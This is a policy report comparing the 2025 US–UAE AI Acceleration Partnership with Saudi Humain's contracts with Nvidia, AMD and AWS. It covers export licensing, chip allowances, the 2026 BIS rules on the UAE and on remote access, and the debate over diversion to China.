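# The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and the US–Saudi Humain deal compared

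## What the United States agreed with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership is a framework for technology cooperation that the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced on May 15, 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It centers on a planned five-gigawatt campus of AI data centers. Two days earlier, in Riyadh, the new Saudi state company Humain had announced agreements with the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Both Gulf countries wanted AI chips, the processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. American firms design the most advanced ones, and in 2025 neither country could import them without the US government's permission.

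### Why the Gulf needed permission

That permission takes the form of an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues licenses to ship a controlled item to a named buyer, often with conditions. Whether a shipment needs a license depends partly on its destination, and BIS sorts countries into lists called Country Groups. Group A:5 is a favored list, and the D groups are restricted. D:3 concerns chemical and biological weapons, D:4 concerns missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE was in both D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5 and published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

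BIS began restricting advanced chips in October 2022, with China as the target. A year later it extended the license requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The rule covered the UAE because it was in D:4, a list about missiles. The law firm ArentFox Schiff counted both Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the newly affected countries, and another firm, Gibson Dunn, gave November 17, 2023 as the effective date. BIS created an exception for some weaker chips, but exporters needed a regular license for the most advanced data center chips, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

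The extension was a response to concern about diversion, in which chips reach a buyer or country not authorized to have them. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* says the added countries have a heightened risk of diversion to China, and uses the UAE as its example. The concern had some basis, since Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both had a presence in the UAE, according to Reuters reporting in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The article also cites a source who had told Reuters of organized chip smuggling to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

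In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went further and issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended chip licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Combs's *UAE chip deal* lists 18 close partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, in the top tier, largely free of the limits, and China, Russia, Iran and a few others in the bottom tier. It places the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the middle tier with Israel, Switzerland and India, which could have bought advanced chips only in limited numbers. The rule also put controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

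On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind and replace the Biden-era AI diffusion rule. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that Commerce had adopted a policy of non-enforcement while the rule remained legally in place. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to write a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*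 (2026), which took effect that November, formally repealed the rule.

After the Diffusion Rule was rescinded in May 2025, BIS kept enforcing the older chip license requirement for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, which still included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so neither gained free access to American chips. The rescission removed a planned limit on quantities, which was also the only general standard for how much a middle-tier country could have. Each license now depended on what Washington was willing to grant, so access became a matter for negotiation.

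### The framework with the UAE

The UAE is carrying out its side of the agreement through G42, a state-backed technology group in Abu Dhabi. G42's data center arm, Khazna, runs large sites in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and its cloud company, Core42, operates GPUs in the UAE and abroad, including in Texas and New York. Under American pressure, G42 had already begun to remove Chinese hardware and sell its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it.

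The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is four paragraphs long. The United States pledges to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a one-gigawatt AI data center within a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, provided the work meets American security standards. The two governments agree to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days to implement and monitor the framework. The text includes no chip numbers, company names or completion date.

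The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives more detail. G42 would build the campus on ten square miles, power it with nuclear, solar and gas, and run it in partnership with several American companies. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, and the stated idea is that American cloud companies could serve much of it from there. Only US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers" could use the computing power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centers. His description differs slightly from the access rule, since an approved provider could be Emirati, and Core42 is an obvious candidate.

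Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington listed G42's partners in the campus as OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and said the plan for 2026 was 200 megawatts (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

In return, the UAE agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Taken literally, this would oblige the UAE to put money into another five gigawatts of data centers in the United States if the Abu Dhabi campus is finished. But financing counts as much as building, and neither government published a timetable or a way of measuring "as powerful". The pledge is part of a larger one the UAE made in March, to invest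 $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, so it is hard to tell how much of the money is additional. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology.

The deal's best-known number, 500,000 chips a year, appears in none of these documents. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE could be allowed to import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year from 2025. The Algemeiner's *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed*, which relays Reuters' reporting, describes this as a preliminary agreement that had alarmed parts of the US government on security grounds. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* gives the number as "as many as" 500,000 and adds that the official statements did not identify the chips for the campus.

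*AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a guaranteed import quota, of which G42 would keep 20%, or 100,000 chips a year, and American companies would get the rest. That split fits the published language about hyperscalers and may well be what the negotiators had in mind. But neither government published the quota or the split in May 2025, and "guaranteed" is much firmer than what the Reuters sources had said, so the number is best treated as a ceiling under discussion.

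### Humain's contracts

Humain was a few days old when it signed its first contracts. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman founded the company as a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which has about $1 trillion in assets. Its business includes data centers, cloud services, Arabic language models and AI applications. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would put it behind only the United States and China.

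The Nvidia agreement is the most specific about chips. NVIDIA (2025) and Humain announced that the first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 Grace Blackwell chips, a product some press reports misnamed. Humain also plans data centers with up to 500 megawatts of capacity and "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs over five years. The companies gave no price. They said Humain would make the investment and build the sites, so Humain would presumably own the equipment, with Nvidia as the supplier. In a companion announcement, NVIDIA (2025) said that the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government body, would deploy up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs, which are separate from Humain's order.

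AMD and Humain announced that they would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, but they did not say how many chips this would involve (AMD, 2025). Humain would oversee delivery of the data centers, power systems and fiber links, and AMD would supply processors and software. The companies did not state how they would divide the $10 billion or who would own the machines. Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD* reported a joint venture that also included the networking company Cisco, with the first 50 megawatts due by the end of 2025, but AMD and Humain described the deal as an agreement and a collaboration. They also described a network of computing centers from Saudi Arabia to the United States, so some of the 500 megawatts might be outside the kingdom.

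AWS is a different sort of partner because it runs data centers itself. Amazon and Humain announced plans to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia, with dedicated AWS servers and networks and the company's usual AI services. Humain would build products there for its own customers and work with AWS on a marketplace of AI software for the Saudi government. The description suggests that AWS would operate the zone, but the companies did not say who would own what. The money covers services and training as well as hardware, and is in addition to the $5.3 billion that Amazon was already spending on an ordinary cloud region in the kingdom. The announcement gives no power capacity, chip count or timeframe, so this is the hardest of the three contracts to compare with other deals.

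### A framework and a set of contracts

Patel and colleagues wrote that the Saudi agreement "follows a different playbook from the UAE's". The first difference is who signed. The Abu Dhabi agreement was between two governments. The UAE took on security and investment obligations, which a joint working group was to follow up, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the partnership as a government-to-government framework. The Riyadh deals were between companies, with Humain paying its suppliers for equipment. None of the three announcements contains a commitment from the Saudi government to the US government about where the chips would go or who could use them.

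The American government was involved in Riyadh, but in a broader deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) describes a Saudi package with nearly $142 billion in arms sales, along with gas turbines, aircraft and a plant for intravenous fluids in Michigan. It contains little about AI. The Saudi data center developer DataVolt would invest $20 billion in AI data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States, and a group of companies (Google, DataVolt, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber) would invest $80 billion in technology in both countries. The document does not mention Humain, a framework for AI, any terms about chips, or anything like the Emirati promise to match capacity at home with capacity in America.

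A contract with Nvidia cannot authorize an export, so the Saudi side still needed licenses from BIS. AMD listed export regulations and licensing requirements among the risks to its forecasts, which is standard language for a listed company, but in this case the sales did depend on licenses. The UAE was better placed because its framework gave it a political commitment from Washington and a forum in which to press for licenses, though the text grants none. The Commerce Department did not authorize GB300 sales to G42 and Humain until November 2025.

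### Chips and megawatts

Some of these promises are stated in chips and others in units of power, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation think tank, estimated that the five-gigawatt campus would support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, as Combs reported. That works out to two kilowatts per chip, which should include cooling, networking and other overheads because the estimate starts from the capacity of the whole campus. The table uses this figure throughout.

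| Promise | As announced or reported | At 2 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's first Nvidia order | 18,000 chips | 36 MW |
| Saudi Data & AI Authority | up to 5,000 chips | 10 MW |
| Humain and Nvidia, over five years | up to 500 MW | 250,000 chips |
| Humain and AMD, over five years | 500 MW | 250,000 chips |
| First phase of the Abu Dhabi campus | 1 GW | 500,000 chips |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 2.5 million chips |
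| UAE imports per year (press reports) | 500,000 chips | 1 GW |
| G42's share per year (SemiAnalysis) | 100,000 chips | 200 MW |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates based on the B200. AMD's chips differ from it, and newer Nvidia chips, including the GB300, draw more power, so a given site can hold fewer of them. This matters a little for Humain, because 250,000 chips is already at the low end of "several hundred thousand", and 500 megawatts would support fewer chips if each drew more power.

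Humain's first order would fill less than 4% of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Its plans with Nvidia and AMD total one gigawatt of chips over five years, while the UAE would reportedly import that much every year. Five years of such imports would come to 2.5 million chips, the number Heim estimates would fill the campus. G42's 20% share would be 500,000 chips, or one gigawatt, about the same as Humain's planned total. On these numbers, the two national companies sought similar amounts, and the UAE's large lead came from the chips that American companies would own or use there.

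## How the chip terms and security conditions compare

Six months after the announcements in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department gave G42 and Humain the same permission on the same day. But in July 2026, BIS exempted specified buyers in the UAE from chip licensing, while buyers in Saudi Arabia still need licenses.

### Equal allowances in November 2025

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued on November 19, 2025, allows each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The word "equivalent" suggests that BIS would convert other chips, such as AMD's, by performance and count them against the same ceiling. The department did not say whether it was counting GB300 modules or individual GPUs. Each Nvidia GB300 module holds two GPUs, so 35,000 modules would be 70,000 GPUs.

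On the lower reading, the allowance is 35,000 chips, which would draw 70 megawatts at two kilowatts per chip. That is 7% of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi and 7% of the gigawatt Humain had planned with Nvidia and AMD. The allowance would cover Humain's first order of 18,000 chips and leave 17,000. G42 got far less than the 100,000 chips a year that SemiAnalysis had described, and the department authorized a total rather than a yearly rate.

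Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. It said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that some details were still unsettled on the day of the announcement.

G42 says it runs American chips inside a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that Humain will not buy equipment from Huawei. Outsiders cannot tell whether BIS required either of these things, or what would happen if a company failed to do what it said. Amin's promise covers only suppliers, and the Commerce Department did not address in November 2025 whether Humain may rent its chips to Chinese customers.

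Microsoft had licenses for the UAE by then. Brad Smith, its president, wrote in early November 2025 that the company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there under Biden-era licenses. In September 2025 it received permission for the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of GB300s. The A100 dates from 2020 and is many times slower than a GB300, so the September license covered far fewer than 60,400 physical chips. It still indicated that Washington was willing to license an American cloud company before G42.

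On November 18, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, a government-level agreement that the kingdom had lacked in May. The White House said the partnership would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence, but announced no chip numbers or licensing terms with it. The working group for the UAE's framework, due within 30 days, did not meet until March 2026.

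### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

BIS's rule for the UAE took effect on July 10, 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives mostly military reasons for the rule, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule covers much more than chips, including military items, commercial satellites and equipment for oil production and nuclear power.

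BIS was enforcing the chip license requirement mainly by Country Group, so the UAE's move to A:5 would by itself have freed almost every buyer in the country from the requirement, except companies with parents in China or another D:5 country. To prevent this, BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and then exempted particular buyers, as it explained in the Federal Register. An exporter needs no license if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) and all the end users are approved entities, meaning buyers named in Supplement No. 8 of the rule.

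The supplement covers three sets of buyers:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- **G42 and Core42.** They may receive chips without a license, but not the military and other sensitive items that the rule opens to the government.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They may receive both chips and the other items, such as thermal imaging cameras for guarding data centers.

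Several partners in the Abu Dhabi campus, including SoftBank, Cisco and Nvidia, are not on the list. This need not delay the project, because purchasers and intermediaries do not have to be listed. For example, SoftBank could pay for chips that OpenAI receives and uses.

Other companies can ask to join. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally takes part in reviewing export licenses, has no stated role.

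MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm, is not an approved entity, but BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications involving it. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to this statement and called for Howard Lutnick to testify. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

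The rule sets no limit on volume, so the 35,000-chip ceiling no longer restricts G42 while its approval lasts. It also lists no security or reporting conditions for chips that approved entities receive without a license. The conditions on G42's 2025 authorization presumably still apply to chips bought under it, and G42 may have given further undertakings in private. But under the published text, the later chips carry fewer conditions. BIS cites other protections, including the UAE's own export controls and an American export control officer stationed in the country. Approved entities also remain subject to the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations.

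BIS says the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its data centers with investment in American ones, but the rule does not make any buyer's approval depend on that investment.

### Must G42 become American?

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply through the 30-day process to stay on the list. It did not define the term, which could refer to where a company is headquartered, where it is incorporated or who owns it. These would be very different requirements for G42.

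The binding text, in a note to the supplement, is stricter than BIS's explanation. The approvals expire automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS", and the note does not mention ownership. So even if G42 had become American by April, it would apparently still need BIS to publish a notice.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relays a September Bloomberg report of exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars. G42 had not settled the size or form of the deal. Jiemian's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026) lists its existing investors as the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft.

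That list matters for the ownership clause because G42 already had two American shareholders in July 2026, and BIS still classed it as a UAE-based company. Another minority stake may therefore not satisfy the clause. If BIS wants majority American ownership, Abu Dhabi would have to give up control of its national AI company. A new approval looks easier, and it would leave the decision with the commerce secretary.

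### Saudi Arabia's position

The July rule does not mention Saudi Arabia, and BIS appears to have issued no comparable upgrade for it by early December 2026. The kingdom remains in group D:4, so the 2023 license requirement still applies. The most recent change, the remote access rule of November 2026, confirmed this by restoring the requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries to the text of the regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

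Humain therefore still depends on its 2025 authorization and any further licenses BIS grants. Its plans with Nvidia and AMD imply roughly half a million chips, about 14 times the published allowance.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A license requirement for shipping chips does not stop a Chinese company from using them over a network. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a company with a Chinese parent wanted to install advanced chips in its own data center in Dubai or Riyadh, the exporter needed a license, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)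 confirms. But the regulations generally did not prevent the same company from renting chips from a local operator, although BIS could restrict such customers through conditions in the operator's license.

The November 2026 rule narrows the gap. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. An exporter now needs a license if it knows chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS decides license applications case by case.

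"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, the generation before Blackwell, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold then works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

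Blackwell chips have more than twice the TPP of an H100, so a few hundred of them, about 1% of the 35,000 chips in each Gulf authorization, would reach the limit. An operator cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites, because BIS treats linked data centers that work together as a single data center.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. According to Morrison Foerster, a data center's owner or operator needs a license if the center starts selling computing power above the threshold after the chips arrive. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment on it until January 19. Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier services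 contestable. The rule has one sizable exemption, for commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese social media company could still rent Gulf chips to choose which videos its users see.

In the UAE, the rule adds a restriction that BIS left out in July. By then, G42 and the eight American companies could import chips without a license, and the July text set no limit on their cloud customers. The new control is in part 744, which still applies to approved entities, so G42 needs permission before it supplies a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. In Saudi Arabia, every shipment of advanced chips already needed a license, so BIS could have set such limits privately for each buyer, and the rule adds a public minimum.

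The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may downgrade their export status. This threat matters more to the UAE than to Saudi Arabia, because the UAE has A:5 status to lose. Both countries could lose access to chips, however, because BIS also listed new license requirements and import restrictions as possible penalties.

### The terms side by side

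| Term | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | July 2026 rule; group A:5, with licensing kept for buyers not on the list | Individual licenses; group D:4 |
| Volume | No published cap for approved entities | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain |
| Who may buy | Without a license: government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies. Others need a license | Humain, under its authorization; others need their own license |
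| Ownership | G42 and Core42 must become US companies or seek fresh approval | No published condition |
| Monitoring | Export control officer in the country; joint working group; reporting conditions on G42's 2025 authorization | Reporting conditions on Humain's authorization, with BIS checking compliance |
| Expiry | April 6, 2027 for G42 and Core42; no date for the others | No published date |
| Chinese cloud customers | License needed above 12 million TPP | Same |
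| Public text | Full rule; the 2025 conditions are unpublished | A short press statement; the conditions are unpublished |

### Four shipments

Suppose that Nvidia has 10,000 GB300s to deliver in January 2027.

If the buyer is G42, Nvidia checks that G42 and all end users are on the list. It must also ask about G42's cloud customers, because the remote access rule would apply if Nvidia knew that a Chinese company would get computing power above the threshold. If the answers are satisfactory, Nvidia can ship without applying to BIS. The same delivery in May 2027 would need a license, unless BIS had renewed G42's approval.

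**Microsoft in the UAE** faces the same checks on end users and Chinese customers, but its approval, which covers its subsidiaries, has no expiry date. Sixteen months earlier, Microsoft needed a license for this kind of shipment.

Nvidia needs a license to ship to Humain. The 2025 authorization would cover the 10,000 chips if Humain has enough of its allowance left and is meeting the security and reporting requirements. If Humain had already received the 18,000 chips in its first order, this shipment would bring the total to 28,000. Another 10,000 would exceed the allowance, and BIS would have to approve more.

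AWS would need a license to import chips into Saudi Arabia for its own data center. Amazon can bring chips into the UAE without a license, but that approval doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, where American-owned companies get no general exemption. Humain's authorization might help if Humain bought the chips and AWS only operated them, depending on the unpublished conditions. The rules are looser for AWS in Malaysia, one of five countries that BIS singled out in November for a high risk of diversion. BIS exempted companies headquartered in the US from the new license requirement there, provided the exporter reports the shipment, but it did not extend that exemption to the D:4 countries, which include Saudi Arabia.

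## The case for and against supplying both countries

Almost everyone in this debate accepts selling the Gulf some chips. They disagree about how many to sell, who should control them, and what the United States should ask for in return.

### Sell, restrict or bargain

The Trump administration wants other countries to build their AI on an American "stack", the set of chips, cloud services and models that work together. CSET quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as saying in July 2025 that the administration wanted "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack". A country whose engineers have built everything on Nvidia chips and American clouds would find it slow and expensive to move to Chinese ones, so each sale would bring in money and later give the United States influence.

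Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that turning away two countries that had shown a clear preference for American technology would create a vacuum "that China will be quick to fill" (Soliman, 2025). In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), he calls the contest with China a "compute marathon", in which the side with more computing power leads, so the United States needs capacity abroad as well as at home. He counts chips in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh as American capacity, which is more plausible for a Microsoft data center than for one that Humain owns.

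Some supporters stand to profit. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a May 2025 commentary by Tobias Feakin for the British defense think tank RUSI, calls the new policy a "bonanza" for companies such as Nvidia, AMD and AWS. It also reports that Sam Altman dismissed the security fears as "naïve". Altman runs OpenAI, the main tenant of Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the opposing case in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, days before Trump's visit. They expect AI to shape economic and military power, and they object to leaving it "at the whims of autocratic regimes". They warn that China could steal American technology in the Gulf or use American AI systems there. The two monarchies, which have spied on US citizens before, could use the chips for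 surveillance and hacking. The United States could also come to depend on the region for computing as it once did for oil.

Even so, they would allow some sales. American companies could build some data centers with partners such as G42 but would have to keep their largest operations out of the region. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

Feakin shares the concern about surveillance and repression, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that governments could use civilian chips for military programs or authoritarian rule. The July 2026 rule made this risk more concrete in the UAE, where government agencies and the armed forces can now receive AI chips without a license. But Feakin notes that China has already invested in surveillance technology in the Gulf. Withholding American chips would therefore not end the surveillance, though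 it might limit the systems' capabilities.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, also from 2025, proposes a third option, selling the chips but demanding policy changes in return. Gulf states would limit their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies, replace Chinese cloud services in government, and help pay for data centers in the United States and American cloud services in poorer countries. CSET likewise sees value in the partnerships but fears that without oversight they will become "U.S.-led AI diffusion in name only". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want several of the same conditions and disagree with Lawfare mostly about how many chips to sell.

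### Diversion and remote access

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip either by having it smuggled into China or by renting remote access to it from a data center elsewhere.

The most prominent current case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for AI training and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, as Faisal reported in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Selling a listed company anything covered by US export rules requires a license, which BIS will deny by default for these seven. BIS cited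 a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny points out in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than BIS on the general problem of smuggling. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that, regretfully, he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Export control relies heavily on sellers to vet their own customers, so a conflict of interest at Nvidia would matter in the Gulf too.

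None of the seven companies is in the Gulf. The most serious allegation against a Gulf company concerns technology other than AI chips. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly provided Huawei with technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. Reuters has also reported one source's account of organized AI chip smuggling from the UAE. Neither is a documented case of a Gulf data center losing AI chips to China. But the lack of such a case is weak evidence of security, because Gulf data centers had few advanced chips to lose. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that only a "first batch" had reached G42 before July 2026.

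G42 responds that it watches its own sites closely. It screens customers, workers and visitors, bars Chinese nationals from working at the data centers, and monitors computing loads for signs that a customer is training a dangerously large model, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In February 2026, G42 announced plans for an "enhanced assurance framework" covering its American chips, The National (2026) reported. In the same National article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who ran chip export policy in the Biden White House, objects that the buyers have ties to Chinese security services.

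Smuggling is the easier of the two problems to police, because a chip's location can be tested. Suppose a server in Abu Dhabi sends a message that only one particular chip can answer, and the reply arrives five milliseconds later. Light travels 1,500 kilometers in that time, so the chip is at most 750 kilometers away and cannot be in China. The Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

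A location test can't detect renting, since the chip stays where it should be. An inspector would need to know who the customer is and who owns it, and a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary in a third country. Just Security warned in July that the UAE upgrade had removed limits on Chinese remote access, because BIS had imposed them through licenses that G42 no longer needed. The November rule partly addressed this by setting a public threshold for large Chinese customers, but BIS's chief has said that enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

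Congress may soon add to these rules. House and Senate leaders have agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defense bill, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. They had yet to become law in early December. Two of the bills deal with chips directly:

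- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales. If that window covers friendly countries, it would affect Humain, which needs licenses, but not G42 while its exemption lasts.
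- **The Chip Security Act** would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, which should cover both Gulf countries.

The Chip Security Act may be weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the version a House committee passed in March would let the department choose periodic audits instead of location signals. An operator that knows when an audit is coming has time to hide a problem. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Meanwhile, Nvidia has said it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track chips for government audits. Nvidia's requirement would seem to cover Core42 and Humain.

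Regular, unannounced inspections would settle much of this dispute if the results on chip counts and customers' ownership were published. The UAE has the worse history, because of the Huawei allegation, but also the more developed security system. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think Saudi Arabia may be the less reliable partner, since China is its largest trading partner and oil customer and it has kept close ties with Russia. Those ties are evidence about motive, however, and BIS can still refuse Humain's next license.

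### Could Huawei supply the Gulf?

Soliman's vacuum argument holds only if buyers refused American chips would accept Chinese ones and China would have enough to sell them. There is some evidence that they would accept them. The Emirati government's TAMM services platform runs on Tencent Cloud, and Huawei Cloud has been helping the Saudi government build a data platform, according to Lawfare. The American Security Project, another think tank, argues that the earlier American controls ceded influence over the region's AI sector to China.

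The claim that China could supply the chips is the weaker half of the argument. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in 2025 that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own market, "let alone export at scale". Lawfare agreed, and attributed the shortage to controls on chipmaking tools. CSET was less sure that the shortage would last, and cited research by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek suggesting that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running trained models.

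A crude calculation shows what that would mean. A Blackwell chip has at least twice the processing performance of an H100, so one Blackwell is worth about three and a third Ascends:

35,000 × 2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 117,000 Ascends

Huawei would need that many chips to match one company's 2025 allowance, and almost 1.7 million to match the 500,000 in the first gigawatt at Abu Dhabi. Performance on paper also leaves out software, networking and power, where a cluster with three times as many chips is at a disadvantage.

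Huawei has presumably improved since 2025. But the smuggling that Huang described suggests China still lacks enough good domestic chips, since Chinese customers would otherwise have little reason to take the risk. The MATCH Act, the third bill in the defense package, is meant to prolong that shortage by restricting sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

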